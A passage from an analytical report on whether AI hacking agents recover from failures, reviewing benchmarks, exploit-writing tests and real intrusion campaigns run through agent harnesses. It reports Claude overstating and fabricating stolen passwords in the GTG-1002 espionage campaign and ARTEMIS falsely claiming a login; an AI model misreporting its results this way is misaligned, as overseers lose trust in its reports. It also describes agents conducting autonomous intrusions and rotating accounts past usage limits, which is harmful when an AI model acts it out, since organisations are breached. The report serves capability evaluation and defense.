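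Theori's result shows how persistence in submitting patches can lower a score. Only 20 of its 63 counted patches were correct, and many of the wrong ones were concentrated in a few challenges. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits had reported that Theori was willing to submit up to two patches for unproven flaws for each patch backed by a PoV. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have scored about 16 points more and taken second place, which it missed by less than nine points.

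According to the study, no team had tried using language models to make the surrounding software more robust, for example when a project had an unusual build process. The failures of 2025 therefore don't show that agents were incapable of this kind of recovery. The teams had assigned agents to repair only other people's programs. Repairing the teams' own systems remained the job of the team members, whom the rules did not allow to make repairs at the time.

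### Use after the competition

After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the time this phase ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the Redis database, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000. These flaws were not planted, so this phase is better evidence than the final that the systems are useful in practice.

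This work is weaker evidence about recovery, because people could intervene again. The teams had to modify their systems to look for real flaws, accept a wider range of software and write readable reports. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, which usually comes without source code. The teams also dealt with the maintainers of the affected projects, and DARPA took this into account.

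These later results also lack the common conditions that made the final informative. Teams proposed which projects to examine, and could presumably choose ones that suited their systems. They had months instead of hours, and they could restart a stalled system or switch to a newer language model. Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report how many searches found nothing or how often engineers had to step in. The 83 flaws could have come from agents that had improved at recovering from failures, or from much the same agents with people available to fix problems such as a full disk.

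## Older and newer models compared on the same real software

The models, harnesses, budgets and targets all changed between the two rounds of DARPA's competition. A better-controlled test would give an older and a newer language model the same harness, the same targets and the same number of runs, and would count every failure. If the newer model then found clearly more flaws, the gain would come from the model rather than from better engineering, easier targets or extra restarts. This design comes closest to measuring a trend, but it can't show which of the model's abilities improved. The newer model may recover better from failed attempts, make fewer mistakes, or have enough knowledge of software flaws to need less trial and error.

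XBOW, Anthropic and others have published comparisons of roughly this kind since 2025. Most give success rates, which take failed runs into account, but only a few include separate evidence about recovery from failed attempts.

### XBOW's 80-action limit and its mixed models

XBOW's product gives much of its work to a smaller agent called the solver, which has to find and demonstrate a given kind of flaw in one part of a website. XBOW compares models on a fixed set of these tasks. When the solver became too good at the original set, staff collected harder examples from open-source projects. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes the work as a search in which the agent follows false leads for a while and eventually corrects course.

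XBOW stops the solver after 80 actions, such as running a command or a script. Longer runs sometimes succeed, but Ziegler says it is more efficient to start a new agent without the old one's accumulated misunderstandings and false assumptions. This is unusually direct evidence that the agents did not reliably recover from their mistakes, because an agent that reliably corrected its false assumptions would be at least as well placed after 80 actions as a new one. Ziegler doesn't publish success rates for longer runs, so it isn't clear how bad the problem was.

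XBOW also tried using two models in the same run, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a mixture it calls an alloy. Before each action, the harness picked one of the two at random. Each model received the same conversation, with the other's messages presented as its own. Success rates rose from 25% to 40% and then to 55%, though part of the rise came from newer models. Kellogg (2025), describing XBOW's chart in a Bluesky thread, puts Sonnet 4.0 alone at about 45%.

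Ziegler also reports how often at least one of two separate runs succeeded:

| First run | Second run | Success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Alloy | Alloy | 68.8% |

Mixing the models within each run worked better than giving each model its own run. Ziegler suggests that a task may need five good ideas, three of which Sonnet readily produces and two of which Gemini does. Alternatively, one model may get stuck and the other, given the failed attempts, may find a solution. That would be recovery by the pair rather than by either model alone. Mixing two models from the same developer brought no such benefit, which fits both explanations.

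The table also shows roughly how much a restart helps. One alloy run solved 55% of the tasks and two runs together solved 68.8%, so the second run solved about 31% of the tasks that the first had failed. Two runs of Sonnet 4.0 together solved slightly more tasks than one alloy run.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's agent

In August 2025, XBOW put OpenAI's GPT-5 into the same agent. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the agent's success rate on XBOW's benchmark rose to 79%, from 55% with the alloy. On live websites, one run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the alloy had found, while one run with the alloy found 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. These figures would be easier to interpret if XBOW had also reported how much the flaws found in two runs of the same model overlap.

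Successful attacks took a median of 17 actions with GPT-5 and 24 with the alloy. De Moor and Ziegler write that the new agent went straight for its goal and spent less time in dead ends. If so, the gain came at least partly from avoiding failures, not from recovering after them. But the number of actions is a poor measure of recovery, because GPT-5 often wrote a long series of commands as a single action, with later commands depending on the results of earlier ones. An agent can plan for a failure this way and get past it within one action, so a short transcript may contain more recovery than it seems to.

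The model wasn't quite the only change. Kellogg's description of the chart includes a note that GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting, which lets a model think longer before it acts. The result also depended on XBOW's harness. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3, and neither could complete a simulated network attack unaided. De Moor and Ziegler attribute XBOW's different result to its tools and the coordinator that directs its agents. They sell that harness, but their explanation is reasonable.

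They also describe an earlier failure by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. After many minutes of reasoning, it concluded that a website had a certain flaw before it had sent the site a single request. It then wrote an elaborate attack that got every address on the site wrong. A model that reasons for this long without testing anything has little chance to recover, because it sees no failure until the end.

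### XBOW's tests in 2026

XBOW's later comparisons use open-source applications frozen at versions with known flaws. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of these flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. In August 2025, GPT-5 had failed only 21% of XBOW's tasks. The benchmark had presumably become harder, so the two sets of results don't form a single trend. Within the 2026 set, the improvement is large, and GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it.

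The same post comes closest to measuring behaviour after failure separately. XBOW assembled cases in which an agent ought to give up, and GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as earlier GPT models or Claude Opus. It also took about half as long to identify a login that would never work, such as one with a wrong password. Ziegler suggests that training makes giving up hard for models because people reward answers that please them and dislike being told a task is hopeless.

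Ceasing to repeat a hopeless action is a useful step towards recovery, but a model that always gave up at once would get a perfect score on these cases. A fair test would also include cases in which the agent should keep going, and XBOW doesn't report a score for those. GPT-5.5's low miss rate shows that it doesn't give up on everything. Ziegler doesn't say how many cases there were, so the halving could be based on a small sample. When XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its product, Ford (2026) repeated the claim in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that the model is better at judging when to persist, but gave no further figures.

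Ziegler also looked at how many actions the models took before they found a flaw, and wrote that GPT-5.4 had "learned to go faster" and GPT-5.5 "to go further". If the second phrase means that GPT-5.5 kept finding flaws late in its runs, false assumptions may have hindered it less than they hindered models in 2025. GPT-5.5 may also have been solving harder cases that need more steps. XBOW could test this by checking whether starting fresh after 80 actions still works better than continuing.

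In May 2026, XBOW published its test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 with the same limit of 80 actions. If the benchmark was the same as in April, its miss rate was about 10%, close to GPT-5.5's. When both Anthropic models could read the source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6.

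XBOW then took away access to the running website, so the agent had to work from the code. All the models did worse, and their results fell further than when XBOW took away the code instead. Feedback from a running system evidently matters a great deal, even though all the flaws in this test were visible in the code. Mythos Preview's results fell less than the other models', and its lead was larger when it had the code. Together, these results suggest that much of its advantage came from reading code well, which needs little recovery. Removing the site also removed the agent's way of confirming an attack, so the test doesn't completely isolate recovery.

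Mythos Preview also cost far more to run. Ziegler concludes that, depending on the task, letting a cheaper model try several times may make more sense.

A fixed harness suits some models better than others. Ziegler left Claude Opus 4.7 out of the chart because it interacts with XBOW's system in an unusual way, and XBOW (2026) notes that the model may need slightly different prompts. Keeping the same harness may handicap a new model, but adapting it means the model is no longer the only difference. This problem grows with the variety of models, and XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers models from at least five developers.

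### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Firefox

Anthropic's own comparison showed a much larger gap. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The test used a copy of the browser component without Firefox's outer defences, including the sandbox that confines a compromised page.

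Carlini and colleagues don't state how many attempts Mythos Preview made. Extra attempts are still a poor explanation for its 181 successes, because at Opus 4.6's success rate it would have needed tens of thousands of attempts. The 181 are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. Opus 4.6's whole search of Firefox led to fixes for only 22 security-sensitive bugs in that release, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

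Schneier's title refers to a different result. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a later Firefox release after an early version of Mythos Preview had searched the code. The rise from 22 to 271 isn't a comparison of models alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models, and PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* describes the harness Mozilla used to find the bugs. The amount of searching may also have differed.

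#### One run per target

Carlini and colleagues ran another comparison with a clearer number of attempts. They gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters the code of about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

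Restarts can't explain this gap, because each model had only one run per entry point. Even Mythos Preview caused no crash at more than nine in ten entry points, but many may have had no flaw to find, so a run without a crash wasn't necessarily a failure. The published counts also don't show what happened within each run.

#### A thousand runs to search OpenBSD

Anthropic used a simple harness to search for unknown flaws. The agent read the code, formed a theory, ran the program to test it and repeated these steps as necessary, so it had plenty of opportunity to recover from failed attempts. The best-known result was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which lets an outsider crash a machine that runs it. It came from a campaign of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

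The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign cost about $20,000, though it also found other flaws, so it would be unfair to attribute the full cost to this one.

In these thousand runs, the harness told each agent to concentrate on a different file and began with the files most likely to contain bugs. Most of the agents were therefore working on other files and would have missed the OpenBSD flaw however well they recovered from failed attempts. The campaign shows that searching many files worked, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent working on the right file would have found the flaw. Measuring that would take repeated runs on that file. The same limitation applies to the several hundred runs on FFmpeg,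 the multimedia software, which cost roughly $10,000 and found several flaws, one of them 16 years old.

#### Does persistence or knowledge explain the gap?

An older model might fail only because it stops early. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, allows a partial check of this. The task is to build exploits for 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model used the same harness, with a limit of 300 turns. In one version, the harness prompted a model to continue if it stopped too soon.

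Across both versions, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this in either version, so early stopping can't be the main reason for the gap. The only other model to succeed on the public scoreboard did so on two flaws, using a private harness. Anthropic tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

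ExploitBench also records 16 intermediate steps that can lead to full control, which helps show where runs stall. All the models could trigger the flaws, but few got much further. NIST, the US standards agency, has published the same kind of breakdown for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. A researcher could use these records to choose transcripts for closer study, but the records don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked knowledge or because it couldn't recover from a mistake.

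A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 fixed flaws and gave each model two hours per task. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 tasks and Mythos Preview in 157. Including successes through other flaws, the totals were 36 and 226. Some of these extra successes might be recoveries, in which an agent failed to exploit the intended flaw and switched to another, but the agent could equally have noticed an easier flaw at the start. The time limit also favours faster models, because they can fit in more attempts.

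Greater knowledge is harder to rule out as a reason for newer models' better results. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Searching for unknown flaws avoids this problem, since the model can't have read about them in training. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a later test with a similar safeguard, which used only Firefox and Windows flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview produced its first proof-of-concept exploit for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, though such an exploit may show only that the flaw can be triggered. The model can't have remembered these flaws, but it may still have known more than older models about how such attacks generally work.

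### Forescout's yearly test

In early 2025, the security company Forescout tested dozens of models on two exercises in finding a flaw and two in writing an exploit. It repeated the exercises in 2026. Its headline comparison is that 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed exploit development in the first year, whereas in the second all of them passed the research tasks and half wrote a working exploit. The 93% comes from the harder exploit task, though, and the half from the easier one. The four tasks compare as follows:

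| Task | Failed in 2025 | Did not complete it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, first task | 48% | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a flaw, second task | 55% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing an exploit, easier task | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Writing an exploit, harder task | 93% | 6 of 8 |

The set of models also changed. In 2025, Forescout collected 56 models, including small open-source models and chatbots advertised on criminal forums, but couldn't properly test 12. In 2026 it tested only eight, chosen from updated versions of the previous year's best performers and models that did well on other benchmarks. Infosecurity Magazine reports 50 models for the 2026 test, apparently by mistake. Dropping the weakest models would have lowered the failure rates even if no model had improved.

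In 2025, a researcher also helped the models with the exploit tasks by running their suggestions, interpreting errors and steering them away from wrong ideas. Two of the underground chatbots resisted correction and repeated commands that had already failed, which is a clear lack of recovery. In 2026, Forescout gave the models a terminal and let them work alone, so the four that completed the easier exploit task did so without a person to diagnose their failures. This change is more important than it looks from the percentages alone. It was partly due to the new harness, which let the models see the results of their commands directly.

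Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the harder exploit task in 2025 with a researcher's guidance, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed it in 2026 when working alone. Forescout saw cases in which the model made small mistakes in a command, fixed them, and did not return to its original plan. A researcher guiding it, as in 2025, might have prevented this with a single reminder. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex failed both exploit tasks because it refused to attempt them.

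Forescout also added a more realistic task in 2026, using a version of OpenNDS, network software in which its researchers had already found flaws by hand. It ran each of the eight models five times and published all 40 outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw in three runs, and Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 found one in a single run each. Three of the eight models therefore succeeded at least once, but only five of the 40 runs did. In one of its successful runs, Opus 4.6 found a flaw that the researchers had missed. The published outcomes distinguish runs that reported a false flaw from runs that found nothing, but they don't show whether any agent recovered from a mistake.

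### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

A more recent comparison tested two OpenAI models on current, unmodified software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the testing company Irregular produced in cooperation with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular planted no flaws, so the models had to find existing ones, and Astra discovered several zero-days that Sol had missed. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group. Sol solved a slightly higher share of the "hard" challenges (17%) than of the "easy" ones (14%), which suggests that Irregular's difficulty predictions were a poor guide to which challenges Sol could solve.

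Irregular's second test bears more directly on recovery. In its ten long attack scenarios, a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, which completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The gains were smaller on short, well-defined tasks. Sol already succeeded 94% of the time in attacks on simulated networks and 85% of the time in finding and exploiting flaws, and Astra reached 100% in both.

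Astra's advantage could come mainly from better recovery, since long scenarios offer more chances to fail, or from making fewer mistakes. A small improvement in either adds up over a long task. In the 30-step illustration, for the success rate to rise from 27% to 59%, the chance that a step ends the run has to fall from about 4.3% to 1.7%. If both models made a mistake at one step in ten, the newer one would have to recover from 83% of its mistakes instead of 57%. If both recovered from half of their mistakes, the newer one would have to make them at 3.5% of steps instead of 8.5%. Irregular scores success on whole scenarios and doesn't give a separate figure for recovery, so its results fit either explanation.

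## Failed and successful attempts recorded on live networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that chose which of their own runs to describe. Failures are easier to find in records that the system's promoter did not select, such as a university trial that listed what each agent submitted, and logs that attackers left on unprotected servers. Some of these agents kept trying for many hours, but it is much less clear whether they learned from their failures.

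### The ARTEMIS trial on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents on a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines used by staff and students. The professionals had student-level accounts and worked for up to ten hours.

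The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. If the module can't reproduce a finding, it notifies the supervisor, which can then try something else. The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 in every role and once with a mixture of five supervising models, similar to XBOW's alloys.

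| Agent | Model | Valid findings | False or duplicate | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 9 | 2 | Ran for 16 hours; the first 10 counted |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | Ran for 16 hours; the first 10 counted |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | Declared itself finished in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | Declared itself finished in under 2 hours |
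| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | Declared itself finished in under 2 hours |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | Refused the task |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | Refused the task |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | Stalled while exploring the network |

The agents submitted 41 findings, of which 27 were valid. The professionals submitted 71, of which only one was false and one was a duplicate. On a score that rewarded severity and technical difficulty, ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 came seventh.

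#### Giving up and getting stuck

The professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, while Codex and CyAgent stopped early. Incalmo got stuck, and the researchers blame the rigid plan built into its harness. A better language model might not have helped, because the harness allowed no other course.

ARTEMIS kept going much longer than Codex, largely because of its harness. When the supervising model decides that it has found enough, or can find nothing more, the harness summarises the work, clears the model's context and starts another session. The model can learn from the summary, so this is more than a plain restart. But the model may have been just as likely to stop as it was in Codex. GPT-5 found four valid flaws in under 20 minutes with Codex and six in ten hours with ARTEMIS. The ARTEMIS findings were more difficult and scored higher, so the extra time and better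 harness helped, though not in proportion to the extra hours.

ARTEMIS also changed course at the wrong moment. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control a Windows machine through a remote-access device's web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor ones and moved on. Switching from a difficult approach to an easier one counts as recovery only if the new approach can still reach the goal.

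In another case, both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old management server that none of the professionals did. The professionals gave up when their browsers would not load its page, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line. The agents may have hit the same obstacle and recovered, or they may have set their tool to ignore the problem from the start, in which case they had no failure to recover from.

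#### Missing the failure or the flaw

Recovery depends on noticing a failure, and ARTEMIS sometimes didn't. In one case, it tried to log in with a default password, and the server sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server's reply carried a success code. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed.

The researchers also had the GPT-5 version look again for four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It had one run of up to two hours for each flaw at each of five hint levels, which ranged from a detailed hint to only the machine's name. It found the right flaw in 8 of the 20 runs, and found each of the four at least once. In 8 of the 12 unsuccessful runs it reported something else, and in the other 4 it ran out of time without reporting anything. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's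 main weakness was recognising promising flaws, not exploiting them. If so, better recovery from failed attempts would have added little, because the agent often never tried to exploit the right flaw. With only one run per combination, chance may have affected the results considerably.

The trial has other limits. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the agents probably met fewer failures than an attacker would. The researchers designed a second version of the harness after comparing an agent's work with that of a leading professional. If the published results come from this version, people had already helped to correct the harness's weaknesses on the same network. An appendix lists five findings from another run, A0, which is missing from the ranking, perhaps because it used the earlier version.

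### GTG-1002 and false claims of success

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, that used its own model, Claude. A Chinese state-linked group had targeted about thirty large organisations that September. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* notes that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People made decisions at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and which data to take.

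An agent's share of the work doesn't show how often it recovers from failures. It can carry out nine-tenths of the tasks and still depend on a person whenever it gets stuck, because redirecting it takes a moment while scanning a network takes hours. The human decisions that Anthropic describes sound more like approvals than help with failures, so the model probably dealt with many small failures alone.

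Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS's false login was the same kind of mistake. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success won't try another approach, and anyone who reads only its summary will count the unrecovered failure as a success.

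### Three operations from an exposed Cairn server

The most detailed accounts of long failures involve Cairn, an open-source harness for testing a network's defences. In each cycle, a language model reviews the facts confirmed so far and picks one action. Cairn runs the action and records the result as a new fact. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the cycle continues until the model decides it has reached its goal or run out of options, or until the operator stops it. Recovery is possible because the model can take earlier failures into account before it acts again.

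In September 2026, Amazon's threat-intelligence team found a Cairn server that its owner had left on the internet without a password. It contained the operator's instructions and a history of the agents' work. The operator, whom Amazon linked to China with moderate confidence, had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain command-line access. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes three of the operations, based on Amazon's November report.

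At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours trying to take over a database server. Several kinds of attack failed. The agents then used a weakness in a neighbouring program to map the internal network and tried passwords on other services there, but the passwords failed too. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports 148 actions in total, or about one every six and a half minutes.

At another university, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from public sources. They then spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations on several systems, but none worked.

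The successful operation targeted MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical images. About 11 minutes after the agents started mapping the program's functions, they could write files to parts of the server that should have been off limits. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix or mention of it. The headline in IBTimes UK exaggerates the speed, because the agents gained full control of the server only in a later session.

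#### Persistence or recovery?

The password guessing clearly shows persistence but very little recovery, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing except that it was wrong. A simple script could have tried the same combinations, at roughly 80 a minute, without a language model. Collecting real usernames took more skill, but the agents did that before they started guessing.

The 16-hour operation is harder to classify. Amazon says the agents adapted without anyone telling them what to try next, and they clearly did more than repeat one failed action. But an agent that works through a list of familiar attacks also tries something new after each failure. An action that depended on what the agent had learned from an earlier one would be better evidence of recovery. Mapping the internal network and then trying the services on it probably qualifies. For the other changes of approach, the published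 accounts don't show whether the agents worked out why an attack had failed or just went on to the next attack.

Several small recoveries may also achieve nothing, as in the office and web tasks that Duan and colleagues studied. The database server may not have had a flaw that would have let the agents take control. In that case, stopping early would have been the best decision, as in the hopeless cases XBOW uses to test its models. Scoring agents by how long they continue would rank one that spent 16 hours on a dead end above one that recognised it within minutes.

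Help Net Security describes nearly a full day of failures before the agents "finally" found a way in, but mentions nothing from those failures that helped. Presenting the operations in order makes the success look like a recovery, but the successful attack was on different software, and an easy target. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026) points out that MONAI Label does not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server could use the flaw. The agents found that flaw quickly, which is impressive, but they may not have had to recover from anything significant first. The operator's long list of addresses may have mattered more, because it made at least one weak target more likely.

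In one session, the operator also helped the agents by giving them a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and pointing them towards other machines there. Amazon infers that the operator had already used the same flaw to break into that network but, according to Infobae, has not confirmed it.

### How often attackers' agents succeed

Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, studied a different Cairn operator and counted both successes and failures. In August and September 2026, the operator ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to or extracted data from 10 of them. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The operator often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal, although for one target someone had already supplied network addresses and shared passwords.

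The 10 successes include an unknown number of second attempts. Unit 42 believes that the attackers switched to a stronger DeepSeek model when a weaker one failed to breach a target. If the stronger model then got in, the total counts the organisation as one success and omits the earlier failure. As with the Lacrosse system in DARPA's competition, switching models is recovery only if the stronger model received the weaker one's results.

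Most of the flaws were also familiar, such as weak passwords and old bugs the organisations had not fixed. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number and range of attacks but not their complexity. An agent that checks an organisation for many common mistakes can get in through one of them even if nearly all its attempts fail.

NorForge, another security company, found more than 20 unprotected Cairn control panels in October 2026 and attributed them to three criminal groups. The largest group had run over 1,100 attack projects, and roughly one task in ten reached its goal. The successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average, so Amazon's 11-minute figure is a poor guide to how long such attacks usually take.

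The 23-hour average is perhaps the best hint in these records that agents recover from failures during successful attacks. A task that lasts nearly a day offers many chances to fail, and an agent that could not get past any failure would rarely finish it. But the hours may also include password guessing, slow scans or copying data after the break-in. Comparing this average with the one for unsuccessful tasks would show whether the successful ones lasted unusually long or whether Cairn runs for about a day in either case.

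Unit 42 had found a much lower success rate earlier in 2026. In a campaign it described in July, a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the attacker tried more than 460 targets, some by hand, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. After its first attacks failed, the agent searched for other known flaws and concentrated on more valuable ones. This change was sensible and possibly counts as recovery, but it evidently did not often lead to a break-in.

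| Campaign | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | A few |
| DeepSeek with Hermes, described in July 2026 | More than 460 targets | 3 confirmed |
| Cairn operator studied by Unit 42, August and September 2026 | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations |
| Largest Cairn group found by NorForge, described in October 2026 | More than 1,100 projects | About one task in ten |

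These figures don't show that agents improved between July and September. An attempt could be a quick attack on one server or a 50-hour operation against a whole organisation. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or data extraction as a success for its Cairn operator, while NorForge's figure depends on the goal each attacker set. The models, the targets and the amount of human work differed too.

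The totals also show that an attacker may need little recovery from failed attempts. If each of NorForge's projects contained one task, a success rate of one in ten would produce about 110 successes. A criminal who doesn't care which companies he breaks into can make up for failures by adding targets, so recovery matters more to a spy who wants one particular organisation. Unit 42's operator seems to have been closer to the spy, since most of the targets were in chip-making and advanced manufacturing, defence, or human rights and civil society.

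### Attackers' harnesses in Google's 2026 report

Cairn is one of several harnesses that attackers now use. Google's November 2026 report on AI-related threats also names ARTEX, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, all open source. According to the Indian news site Rediff, these systems coordinate specialised agents that look for relatively simple flaws, write attacks and adjust their next actions based on the results. Google saw attackers use Cairn against targets that included the US aerospace sector. It also tracked an attacker who used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October.

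The report also covers the system mentioned earlier that turned published fixes into attacks. Google found it on an exposed server, connected to several language models that the attackers ran themselves. Its search was narrow, like Big Sleep's search of SQLite, so it probably had fewer failures to recover from.

All these harnesses can pass the result of a failed action back to the model. The model needs this to recover within a run, but the feature doesn't show how often the model uses the result well. Google also noted a growing number of attack programs that fail in practice despite their makers' claims, and security teams have to spend time testing them. The makers either did not test the programs on a real target or missed the failure.

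### What defenders can and cannot see

Much of this evidence exists because attackers were careless. Amazon, Google and NorForge found servers or control panels that attackers had left unprotected. In the Hermes case, the agent accidentally made its operator's files public. Logs from more careful attackers are less likely to reach researchers. Those attackers may have better harnesses and higher success rates, or they may perform about the same as the others and hide it better. The success rates in the table therefore cover only the attackers whom researchers caught and may not apply to attackers in general.

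An exposed server is more useful than a company's announcement in one respect, because it usually contains failures as well as successes. Without Amazon's discovery, the university with the database server might never have known that agents had spent 16 hours on it. But the record may be incomplete. Amazon discovered the Cairn server on 10 September, about two days after the campaign began, and the known activity covers about 48 hours. The agents may have stopped because they had finished, or because the operator moved the work elsewhere, in which case an attempt that looks like a final failure could have succeeded later.

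Targets see even less. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked a series of Cairn attacks in October and November 2026. Perplexity's logs recorded about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on one day. Whenever an account reached its usage limit, a new one replaced it. The attacks were clearly persistent, and getting around the limit was a small recovery, but it isn't clear from the requests whether an agent thought of it or a person planned it in advance. Perplexity's staff only learned that the attackers were using Cairn when they examined more than 10,000 files on an unprotected server the attackers controlled.

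Harness logs can also contain the agent's own mistakes. For example, Unit 42 reports that at a US teachers' union, Cairn "logged access to more than one million member records". Investigators can sometimes confirm such an entry with the victim. Otherwise they have to rely partly on the agent's account of its success, which is risky, as the GTG-1002 case shows. The security companies that publish these investigations also sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to choose dramatic cases, but their willingness to report long failures makes their accounts more credible.

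Amazon's decoy servers are another source of evidence. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 they received requests from ARTEX agents containing the agents' working memory from real campaigns. Unlike ordinary network logs, this memory could show what an agent retained after a failed attempt and whether it used that information later. However, a decoy receives only what an agent happens to send it, so researchers may see only a few moments of a run, without its beginning or end.

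AI developers can have much fuller records of their own agents. In August 2026, METR published an independent review of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned during the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic could likewise examine the GTG-1002 attackers' requests and Claude's replies, because the attackers used its model. Attackers who run open models on their own machines leave no such record with a developer. Unit 42's Cairn operator used models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the system that Google found ran on the attackers' own hardware. As more attackers do this, researchers will depend more on exposed servers and decoys to learn what agents do after they fail.

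## Human checking between the agent's output and the published result

The attackers' agents on the exposed servers often worked for hours with little human input. Companies that use agents to find flaws for defenders usually involve people more, because false reports waste maintainers' time. Readers who see only the finished discoveries may credit the agent with work that people did. This could make the agent's recovery from failed attempts look better than it is, depending on when the people helped.

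### Five kinds of human help

| When | What people do | Effect on apparent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Choose the targets | The agent may meet fewer failures, so it can succeed more often without recovering more often |
| Before a run | Prepare the environment, for example by installing missing software | Some failures never happen |
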